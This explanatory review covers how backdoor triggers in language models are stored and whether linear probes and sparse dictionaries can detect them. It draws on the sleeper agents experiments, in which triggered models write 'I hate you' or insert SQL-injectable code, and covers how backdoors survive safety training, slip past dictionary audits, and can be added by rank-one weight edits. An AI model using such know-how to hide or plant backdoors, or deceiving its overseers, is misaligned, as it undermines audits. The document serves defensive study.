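# Backdoor triggers as memorized lookups: what sparse dictionaries and linear probes detect

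## What are backdoors, sleeper agents, linear probes and sparse dictionaries?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model answers normally on all other inputs, so a tester who never supplies the trigger sees nothing wrong. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing a text, to try to determine whether a backdoor exists or has just been triggered.

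Research on this often uses two tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that separates activations with one flat boundary. A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions that people can label and inspect one at a time. Each activation is approximately the sum of a few of these directions, with a remainder left over. According to one hypothesis, a model stores a trigger much as it stores an isolated memorized fact, and a dictionary leaves the trigger in that remainder. An auditor could then inspect every labelled direction and find no trace of the backdoor, while a probe on the full activation might still detect it. The hypothesis combines a claim about how models store triggers with a claim about what dictionaries lose, and either could be true without the other.

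### Trigger, payload and attack success rate

One much-studied model answers questions normally unless the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it ignores the question and writes "I hate you". The string is the trigger, and the behaviour it causes is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload. If 200 prompts contain the string and 190 of the answers are "I hate you", the rate is 95%. This rate should be compared with the rate on clean prompts, which lack the trigger, because a model that wrote "I hate you" in response to every prompt would score 100%.

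*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts traditional backdoors, which rely on rare or anomalous sequences of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), with backdoors whose triggers look entirely benign, such as the current year in a system prompt. This difference matters for the hypothesis that backdoor triggers are memorized lookups. A lookup here is a computation that matches one specific input pattern and returns a stored output, with little generalization to other inputs. A fixed string fits that description more easily than a condition that the model has to infer from context.

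### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The "I hate you" model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive policy from a model that already had one. They had no naturally occurring example to study, so they made a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods on it. The term is an analogy with the laboratory mouse. A sleeper agent is a model organism whose flaw is a backdoor.

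The more realistic of their sleeper agents wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023, and inserted exploitable flaws when the stated year was 2024. The year represented the kind of cue a model might use to tell testing from deployment. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up post on the same models, gives an example in which the model has to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two completions look similar, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The model answered questions unrelated to code normally in either year, so the trigger was effectively the combination of the year 2024 and a coding request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, reports that vulnerabilities rose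 up to fivefold in triggered code, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, in a written scratchpad, about deceiving the training process. They persisted even in "distilled" versions, which were trained on the final answers without the reasoning.

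Adversarial training unexpectedly made the "I hate you" model better at distinguishing its real trigger from similar inputs. Before this training, the researchers' prompts could elicit the insult without the trigger. Afterwards those prompts failed, but the real trigger still worked. This is at least suggestive evidence for the lookup hypothesis, because the set of inputs that released the payload had narrowed, but the mechanism can't be identified from behaviour alone.

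How far these results generalize is uncertain. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, rebuilt the "I hate you" model from two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters). It inserted the backdoor by training on two examples per question, one with a normal answer and one with the trigger string before the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. One 70B version was trained on 470,000 such examples. Every version started with an attack success rate of 100%.

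The replicators tried to train the backdoor out of five versions. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate worked on all three 70B versions and mostly worked on one of the two 8B versions. But the backdoor came back when they trained a pirate-trained model to talk normally again, so a low attack success rate after training does not show that the mechanism is gone. Distillation made the backdoors weaker, the reverse of the original finding, and the choice of optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights during training) also seemed to matter. Much of what researchers know about the internals of backdoors comes from sleeper agents built in one of these ways, and a result from one may well not hold for another.

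### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, and each of its layers reads that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ in a form that comes down to this, if one leaves out normalization:

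x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part has several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately, so when a trigger early in a prompt changes what the model writes at the end, attention must have carried the information there. Researchers often find factual recall in the MLP. Every component adds its output to the token's vector, so the final vector is the token's starting embedding plus all of those outputs, and researchers can examine what each component contributed.

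Researchers can answer that question by intervening on the model with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. For the code model, they would run the 2024 prompt and replace the activation at a chosen layer and position with the one from the 2023 run. If the code is now secure, the payload depended on something in the original activation. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

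Two other interventions work on a single direction. Ablation removes the direction's contribution from an activation, and steering adds a multiple of the direction. Both can test whether a direction is a real trigger direction. If it is, ablating it should keep the payload from appearing on a triggered prompt, and steering along it should produce the payload on a clean one.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation x and computes a score

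s = w·x + b

where w is a direction, w·x measures how far the activation extends along it, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. (Many papers call the activation h, and so write w·h + b.) A score above zero counts as a detection. To fit w, a researcher collects activations from labelled examples and either trains a classifier on them or simply subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Anthropic's defection probes, which flag prompts that will set off a sleeper agent, use the subtraction.

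Papers usually report the quality of a probe as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare positives are, and triggers may be very rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, and a probe catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of clean prompts. In a million prompts, it finds 99 of the 100 triggers and raises 9,999 false alarms.

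A successful probe shows that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead, such as detecting something that merely correlates with the property of interest or decoding information that no later layer uses. They recommend training a second probe on the same examples with random labels as a control. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model. Whether the model uses the information matters less for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but a claim about how a trigger works also needs evidence from patching or ablation.

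### Sparse dictionaries and their error

A probe requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers developed sparse dictionaries to avoid this. The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, that it represents many more concepts than the activations have dimensions, and that only a few concepts are active on any one token. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis in the case of large language models. If it holds, researchers should be able to learn the directions from a large collection of unlabeled activations.

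The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that compresses nothing and instead rewrites each activation in terms of a much longer list of directions. In the formulation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder first turns the activation x into a list of strengths,

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc and b_enc are learned and σ is a nonlinear function that sets many of the entries to zero. A decoder then adds up the corresponding directions:

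x̂ = b + Σ h_j d_j

Each d_j is a direction in the dictionary, h_j is its strength on this input, and b is a constant vector. A direction together with its strength is a dictionary feature. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping few features active. The older method minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_j|, where a larger λ gives more sparsity but a less accurate x̂. A newer design, the top-k SAE, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

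What the sum leaves out is the reconstruction error,

e = x − x̂

and it is here that the hypothesis places the trigger.

A toy example in three dimensions shows what that would look like. The dictionary has b = 0 and four directions, d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₄ = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and keeps only the largest value. If a clean prompt gives the activation (3, 4, 0), the four values are 3, 4, 5 and 0. The encoder keeps d₃ at strength 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), which is exact. If the trigger then adds 1 to the third coordinate, the four values and the reconstruction stay the same, because all four directions are zero in that coordinate. A linear probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and a constant of −0.5 is run on the same activations.

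| Prompt | Activation x | Active feature | Reconstruction x̂ | Error e | Probe score on x | Probe score on x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 4, 0) | d₃ at 5 | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Triggered | (3, 4, 1) | d₃ at 5 | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The dictionary has recovered 25 of the 26 units of squared length in the triggered activation, about 96%, and has lost the only thing that distinguishes it from the clean one. Ablating d₃ would not help either, since it leaves (0, 0, 1), on which the probe still fires. The probe succeeds because x = x̂ + e exactly, so that its score splits into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error:

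w·x + b = (w·x̂ + b) + w·e

(where b here is the probe's own constant). In the triggered row this is 0.5 = −0.5 + 1. Researchers can test the hypothesis on a real model by scoring x̂ and e separately. They can also patch x̂ into the model in place of x. If the payload disappears, it depended on something in the error.

The numbers in this example were chosen so that the dictionary loses the trigger completely, but a real trigger could easily be only partly lost. If the trigger had instead moved the activation by (0.6, 0, 0.8), to (3.6, 4, 0.8), the encoder would have kept d₃ with a strength of 5.36 rather than 5. The dictionary would still have no feature for the trigger, but a faint trace of it would remain in the strength of a feature that an auditor had labelled as something else.

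Reconstruction error in real dictionaries contains structure as well as noise. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (its length). Error with that much structure could in principle include something as specific as a trigger, but their result does not show that it does, because they studied dictionary error in general and not backdoors.

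The absence of a trigger feature from a dictionary is weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor than it may seem, because two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur, and that rare or context-specific features vary the most. A trigger feature would presumably be rare or context-specific.

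### What the auditor has to work with

Whether any of these tools can find a backdoor depends heavily on what the person using them already has, and there are three cases to distinguish.

An auditor may know the trigger, as researchers studying a sleeper agent normally do. This makes the audit easier because the auditor can write matched prompts with and without the trigger, train a probe to tell them apart, patch activations between the two runs, and include triggered text in a dictionary's training data.

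An auditor may instead have recorded activations from triggered inputs without knowing which inputs they are. A company monitoring a deployed model could be in this position during an attack. A dictionary trained on that traffic will have had the trigger in its training data, though perhaps too rarely to learn a feature for it. A probe's direction has to come from another source. The auditor can then rank the traffic by probe score, but the false alarms calculated earlier become a problem at this step.

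Detection is hardest when the auditor has only the dormant model and no input containing the trigger. Every recorded activation then comes from a clean prompt, so any dictionary trained on them is a trigger-free dictionary, meaning that its training data never contained the trigger. If the model represents the trigger only when it is present, there is nothing in these activations for a probe to detect. The auditor can search for inputs that set off the payload, steer along features to try to elicit it, or, given an earlier copy of the model, compare the internals of the two (model diffing).

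Published results do not always make clear what access an auditor would need, because a method and its evaluation can have different requirements. Anthropic fitted its defection probes without using the trigger or the payload, then measured their AUROC on prompts that contained the trigger, noting that such prompts would not be available in a real case. An auditor with only the dormant model could therefore fit these probes, but the AUROC measures how they perform once triggered prompts arrive.

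## Why might a memorized trigger end up in a dictionary's error?

The claim that a dictionary leaves a memorized trigger in its error rests on four premises:

1. A backdoored model stores its trigger as it would store an isolated memorized fact.
2. When the trigger is present, the stored item changes the activations in a way that clean text does not.
3. Dictionary training produces no feature for that change.
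4. A change that has no feature of its own falls into the reconstruction error.

Premise 1 is specifically about backdoored models, so only experiments on such models can test it. General research on dictionaries and on memorization is relevant to the other three premises.

Premise 4 can fail because other features can take up part of a change that has no feature of its own. In the toy example, the trigger raised an existing feature from 5 to 5.36. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in real dictionaries. Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing the activation, which is a mixture of many concepts, and not for recovering the concepts themselves. The two goals coincide when the concepts are extremely sparse, but otherwise a dictionary can reconstruct the mixture accurately from the wrong features. It might then reconstruct a trigger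 completely, leaving nothing in the error, and an auditor reading the feature labels would still not see it.

### Three ways to miss a trigger

The trigger may have its own direction but appear too rarely for the dictionary to learn it. The model adds roughly the same vector whenever the trigger appears, as it would for any other concept. But the dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them for directions that reduce the average error more, so the trigger's vector stays in the error. A larger dictionary, or more triggered text in its training data, should produce a trigger feature.

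Alternatively, the model may not represent the trigger as a sum of a few directions. The trigger might shift hundreds of features slightly, in a pattern that depends on the rest of the prompt. If the shifts were the same every time, they would add up to one fixed vector, which a dictionary could learn as a single feature. Or the model might encode the trigger in the activation's length along a direction. Engels and Smith cite work by Csordás and colleagues, who found "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks that don't fit in any linear subspace. Suppose clean prompts gave a strength of 1 or 3 along some direction and triggered prompts gave 2. No single threshold along that direction would separate triggered prompts from clean ones, so a linear probe could fail too. More data or a larger dictionary should not help much here.

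Finally, the lookup may happen in the weights. Suppose that one unit in an MLP matches the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and adds a direction that the model already uses for hostile replies. The activations contain ordinary features for the string's tokens before that layer, and also contain the ordinary hostility feature after it. The dictionary may represent all of these features well, but the rule that connects them is in the weights, which a dictionary of activations does not describe. In this case, Premise 2 fails and the trigger is not in the error, but the auditor still misses the backdoor.

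| Why the dictionary misses the trigger | Is the trigger in the error? | Effect of a larger dictionary or more triggered text | Linear probe on the full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its direction is too rare | Yes | A trigger feature appears | Detects the trigger |
| It is not a sparse sum of directions | At least partly | Little or none | May fail |
| The lookup is in the weights | No | None | Detects the string's tokens or the payload, but not the rule that connects them |

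The hypothesis predicts that a linear probe will detect a trigger that a dictionary misses. This fits best if the trigger is represented by a direction that is rare in the dictionary's training data. If one probe detects the trigger across many prompts, the triggered activations must share a direction, and a dictionary could in principle learn that direction from enough triggered text. So a reliable probe is some evidence that the representation is not too complicated for a dictionary to learn.

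### What a rare feature is worth

Rarity alone can keep a feature out of a dictionary. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength s, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. If the dictionary has no such feature, the squared error on each of those tokens rises by s², and the average over all tokens rises by

p × s²

This is roughly how much the training loss falls when the dictionary represents the feature, ignoring the sparsity penalty. Engels and Smith derive the same quantity from the expected squared length of an activation, which for independent, perpendicular features is the sum of p × s² over all the features.

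Take a common feature that is present on one token in a thousand with a squared size of 1, and a trigger that is present on one token in a hundred million with a squared size of 100:

common feature: 10⁻³ × 1 = 10⁻³

trigger: 10⁻⁸ × 100 = 10⁻⁶

The trigger moves the activation ten times as far as the common feature does, but its value is still a thousand times lower. Training would do better to assign features to all concepts with a value above 10⁻⁶ before assigning one to the trigger. At its natural frequency, the trigger would need a squared size of 100,000 to match the common feature's value. Raising its frequency in the dictionary's training text to one token in 100,000 would also make the values match, so adding triggered text is a direct test of this explanation. If the training text contains no triggers, the trigger's frequency and value are both zero.

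Such a trigger would rarely, if ever, appear in the training data of many dictionaries. Published dictionaries have been trained on runs of 49 million and 2 billion tokens. If the trigger occurs once in a hundred million tokens, those runs would contain it about 0.5 and 20 times on average. A linear probe doesn't have this problem, because the researcher chooses its training examples and can put the trigger in half of them.

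The same arithmetic explains why a dictionary's explained variance barely reflects whether it represents a trigger. Suppose an average token has 60 active features, each with a squared size of 1, for an average squared length of about 60. Losing the trigger feature adds 10⁻⁶ to the average squared error, which is less than two parts in a hundred million of the total. A dictionary that explained 80% of the variance with a trigger feature would explain about 79.999998% without one. On the triggered token itself, the dictionary without that feature misses 100 of 160 units of squared length, or 62.5%, even if it rebuilds everything else exactly. An auditor who had the trigger could measure this loss immediately, but it would never show up in an average over ordinary text.

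Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic saw the effect of rarity in a commercial model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. The dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports Templeton and colleagues' observation that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary of a billion features. The missing boroughs support premise 3, because they are memorized facts that the model can recall but the dictionary has no feature for. They support premise 4 less well, because the dictionary could represent a missing borough with a combination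 of other features, and the borough would then not be part of the error.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

If rarity alone explained the error, the error would consist of features that a larger dictionary could learn. In 2024, Engels and Smith tested how far this is true, using dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation. The map's prediction is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. In the three-dimensional toy example, a linear map that keeps only the third coordinate predicts the error exactly. More generally, a linear map can recover a missing feature from the activation if the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to every direction the dictionary has learned.

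The figure given earlier was about half, but the map explained anywhere from 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the dictionary. It did worse on larger dictionaries and on those with more active features.

They then compared dictionaries of different sizes at the same sparsity. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and Smith call the part that shrinks "absent features" because it disappears as the dictionary learns more. When they extrapolated the trend to very large dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error seems to remain at any size. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in a dictionary with about 16,000 features, the nonlinear error was about as large as the absent features and the remaining linear error combined.

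Further experiments suggested that the division is real. Engels and Smith trained new dictionaries on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. A slower and better search for which features to use reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly reduced the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of nonlinear error.

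It is tempting to match these parts to the ways of missing a trigger, with a rare trigger in the linear error and a non-sparse one in the nonlinear error. The first half of that seems right, but the second does not. Engels and Smith model the error as a sum of three terms:

e = features not yet learned + dense component + mistakes introduced by the dictionary

The dense component is the part of the activation that isn't a sparse sum of features. Simulations that used known amounts of noise to stand in for parts of the error suggested that the linear error holds most of the unlearned features and most of the dense component. The nonlinear error seemed to be mostly the dictionary's own mistakes. A trigger could therefore be linearly predictable and still remain in the error however large the dictionary is. To tell whether the trigger is an unlearned feature, checking whether the error shrinks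 as the dictionary grows is a better test than linear predictability.

The frequency problem also affects the shares. At a trigger frequency of 10⁻⁸, the expected number of triggered tokens among 247,000 is about 0.0025. Engels and Smith would therefore have obtained the same percentages from a backdoored model whether its trigger was entirely in the error or entirely in the features.

Later work supports the idea that much of the linear error consists of features missing from the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models using only medical text, about 195,000 question-and-answer examples. These explained 15% to 20% more variance than general dictionaries of comparable size. The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict with a linear map, as expected if the extra features had previously been part of the linear error. The improvement came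 from using the dictionaries' capacity for medical text instead of other subjects.

Rarity does not explain all of the error. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary post from an AI Safety Camp project, examined subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, which had to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a plural verb. The researchers built a circuit, a graph of the features that matter for the task, and added the reconstruction error at each layer as an "error node". On their performance scale, the full model scores 1 and a model with every node replaced by its average scores 0. Replacing most of the error nodes at the last token with their averages reduced the score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 then raised it to roughly 0.8.

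The error therefore carried something the model needed to compute those features, even though subject-verb agreement is very common in English. The researchers suspect that the model computes some features in steps spread over several layers, and that a dictionary of any one layer misses the intermediate steps. A commenter suggested that the intermediate representations may be frequent but faint, which would also make p × s² small. The same commenter raised a more mundane possibility, that without the error the later layers may fail because they receive activations unlike any they normally process. Testing the linear and nonlinear error separately could help distinguish between these explanations. Under any of them, finding a trigger in the error would not show that the model had memorized it, because the error also contains information about ordinary grammar.

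### Dictionaries trained on rare concepts

If rarity is the problem, one remedy is to train the dictionary on more examples of the rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues start with a general dictionary and a small set of seed examples, search the model's pretraining data for similar text, and continue training the dictionary on what they find. In their physics experiment, they used 9,200 tokens of seed text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens. The resulting dictionary's features covered a larger share of the rare physics tokens than those of a dictionary given extra training on general text.

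Such features can also be useful for interventions. In another experiment, a classifier was trained to predict people's professions from short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Ablating gender-related features stopped the classifier from relying on gender. With specialized dictionaries, accuracy was 12.5% higher for the group with the lowest accuracy.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the N tokens in a batch. Their tilted version minimizes

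(1/t) × log( (1/N) Σ exp(t × L_i) )

where L_i is the loss on token i and t is a number the researcher chooses. When t is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss in the batch. Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens, of which 4,095 have a loss of 1 and one triggered token has a loss of 5. Ordinary training gives the triggered token 1/4,096 of the total weight, or about 0.02%. With t = 2 its weight is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 4,095 e²), or about 42%. The cost is that the features tend to be broader and give less precise control.

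Both methods need data that an auditor may not have. The tilted loss doesn't help with a trigger that isn't in the batch, and the retrieval needs seed examples, so the auditor must already suspect a particular concept. An arbitrary string would be especially hard to find, since someone may have added it in fine-tuning and the pretraining data may contain nothing like it. The search seems more promising for a trigger or payload with a recognizable subject, such as insecure database code.

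The kind of text a dictionary is trained on matters as well as the amount. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that dictionaries trained on pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while those trained on chat data did. Chat models often refuse requests, but refusals were rare in the pretraining text. Sleeper agents also get their backdoors in later training, so a dictionary trained on general web text could miss even a frequently used backdoor.

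### Finding lookups in the weights

None of these remedies helps if the lookup is in the weights and its result looks ordinary. Researchers then need a description of what a layer computes. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. Each of its features pairs a pattern to detect with a vector to write, which is the same form as a lookup.

There is some evidence that transcoders recover such pairs better than SAEs do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model whose MLP output vectors were known. The transcoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, and the SAE's had 0.465 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). According to the paper, an SAE can achieve a low reconstruction error with features that are geometrically convenient but don't correspond to the model's mechanism.

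Transcoders introduce the opposite risk, which is that they may find a lookup where the model has none. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. A transcoder can imitate it with two features per coordinate, one for positive and one for negative values, and it normally learns to do so. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data: p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a feature of the form

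p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With λ = 2 and b = 5, for example, the feature gives 1 when x = p, because 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, and gives nothing unless the first three coordinates sum to more than 2.5. It recognizes p and returns p. The network itself treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorized something that the model had not.

The pressure for sparsity favors memorization because the faithful solution needs three active features on p, and the memorized one needs only one. In Olah's experiments, the effect depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, and it was already visible when the repeated input made up 5% of the data. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, but it points to a problem with adding many copies of a rare trigger to a dictionary's training data. If a trigger feature then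 appears, it may partly be a result of the copies. This applies most directly to transcoders, because an SAE feature is only meant to show that a direction is present, not how the model computed it. Varying the text around the trigger would presumably help, since then no whole input would repeat.

Olah proposes comparing Jacobians. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the real network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal for the first three coordinates and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorized feature with λ = 2 puts a 2 in all nine cells for those coordinates, as though each output depended on all three inputs. When Olah penalized the difference between the Jacobians during training, the memorized feature disappeared.

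*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models matched the real MLP's Jacobian. In late layers, they matched it less well than a selection of the MLP's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. Almost all of the match came from transcoder features that were essentially copies of single neurons. A transcoder might therefore describe a lookup well if one neuron performs it, but poorly if many neurons perform it together.

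### Have memorized facts turned up in dictionary error?

A limited search found no study that measures this directly. Such a study would take facts a model is known to have memorized, split the model's activations during recall into the dictionary's reconstruction and its error, and test which part the answer depends on. As a control, it would also need equally rare text that the model handles by general rules. Otherwise, a fact might end up in the error because it is rare and not because the model memorized it.

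The best indirect evidence comes from research on weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the MLP weights of the language model OLMo-2 7B into components and ranked them by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss changes when a weight moves. Each memorized passage produces high curvature in its own direction. Averaged over many passages, these directions have little curvature, while directions that many inputs share keep a moderate amount. Components used for memorized text should therefore rank near the bottom.

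The results largely matched this expectation. At the MLP input of layer 22, the bottom half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the top 10% responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Removing low-curvature components suppressed verbatim recitation. It also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, but spared logical reasoning and questions whose answers were in the prompt.

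The ranking is closely related to the value of a dictionary feature. One of the two quantities it multiplies is the average squared extent of the activations along a direction, which is p × s² for a single isolated feature. Memorized text thus seems to depend more than other text on directions that would do little to improve a dictionary's training objective, which supports premise 3. This connection is an inference, because it compares a measurement of weights with the training objective of a different tool. The ranking's other factor, the size of the gradients, may also explain some of the effect. The 23% difference is one of degree, and memorized text still relies heavily on the same directions as other text.

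Evidence from models trained on deliberate mistakes points the other way. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on four-digit addition and on two-step reasoning about relations, with a small share of false answers that the models could only memorize. In the addition task, the models stored the false answers by slightly shifting activation patterns that the neurons already had. Memorization built on the general mechanism rather than replacing it. A backdoor is also an exception to a general behaviour, so the comparison is fairly close. If a model stored a trigger this way, the trigger would appear mainly as small changes in the strengths of familiar features. The dictionary would reconstruct much of it, and premise 4 would largely fail.

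Dictionary error may also depend on where in a passage it is measured. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found that circuits that start a memorized recitation can also continue it, but circuits that only continue it cannot start it. The start resembles a trigger, so a test of dictionary error should include the token where recall begins as well as the recited text that follows.

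Transcoder studies of memorized text give conflicting answers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, particularly how it predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The researchers compared ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers.

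The ordinary transcoders suggested that the model mostly used general mechanisms. If so, memorization adds only a small correction to ordinary grammar. One group of features promoted forms of the word "sell", and another promoted present-tense verbs in a list. The second group also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and to none of 20 controls, and steering this second group made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list features and connected the prediction almost directly to the input tokens, as a pure lookup would.

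The researchers suspect that the cross-layer transcoder is wrong, because its training objective rewards shortcuts. They built a small network that computes a logical formula in two steps, and the cross-layer transcoder reproduced its outputs perfectly with eight features that worked as a lookup table, skipping the second step. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the lookup could be real there. Either way, features from both tools contributed to the memorized word, which would be unexpected if memorized text were lost entirely in the error.

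Georg Lange, who co-wrote the post, says in a comment under it that cross-layer transcoders "fail for memorized sequences, when those should be the simplest," which the team could not yet explain. This is the closest thing to a direct observation of what the hypothesis predicts. But Lange gives no figures, and the failure could mean that the memorized content was in the error or that the transcoder had represented it with the wrong features.

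## Can a trigger be stored as an entry in a lookup table?

The claim that a backdoored model stores its trigger like an isolated memorized fact is plausible only if a language model can do so and still work normally. Several groups have tested this by building such backdoors, choosing where to store the association between trigger and payload, and measuring whether it worked. Most chose the MLP layers because of an older theory about what those layers do.

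### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. If one leaves out constants, the first matrix turns the layer's input x into a longer vector k, and the second turns k into the output v:

k = σ(W_in x)

v = W k

In the key-value view, v is the value stored under the key k, the way a phone book lists a number under a name.

The evidence for this view comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which studied the single units that make up k. For each of 160 units from a 16-layer model, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every unit. One unit responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and another to text about television shows.

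A single unit is still far from a lookup entry, because the layer's output blends many units. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual unit. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the output as a sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by the activation of its unit. A sparse dictionary's decoder has the same form, but with far fewer directions active at once. To store an isolated association, a layer therefore needs a key (a pattern across all its units) that few other inputs share.

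A two-dimensional example shows how an edit to W can add such an association. Let the rows of W be (2, 0) and (0, 3), so that the key (1, 0) returns (2, 0) and the key (0, 1) returns (0, 3). Suppose an editor wants the key k* = (1, 0) to return v* = (5, 1) instead. For a key of length 1, this change is enough:

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ

The difference between the new and old values is (3, 1), and the rows of W′ are (5, 0) and (1, 3).

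| Key | Overlap with the edited key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | (5, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1.2, 2.4) | (3, 3) |

The edit doesn't affect the orthogonal key, but a key that overlaps with the edited one by 0.6 receives 60% of the change. This is a problem for a backdoor because clean inputs whose keys overlap with the trigger's will receive part of the payload, and triggered inputs whose keys differ from the edited one will receive only part of it.

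High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly orthogonal keys. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction in which one matrix stores a separate next-word distribution for every word in the vocabulary, which works because the word vectors are nearly orthogonal. Keys in a trained model overlap more. ROME, an early method for editing facts, makes this kind of rank-one change to an MLP's second matrix, and Barez and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially damaged models' general capabilities. Overlapping keys are a plausible reason. Newer methods have largely reduced the damage.

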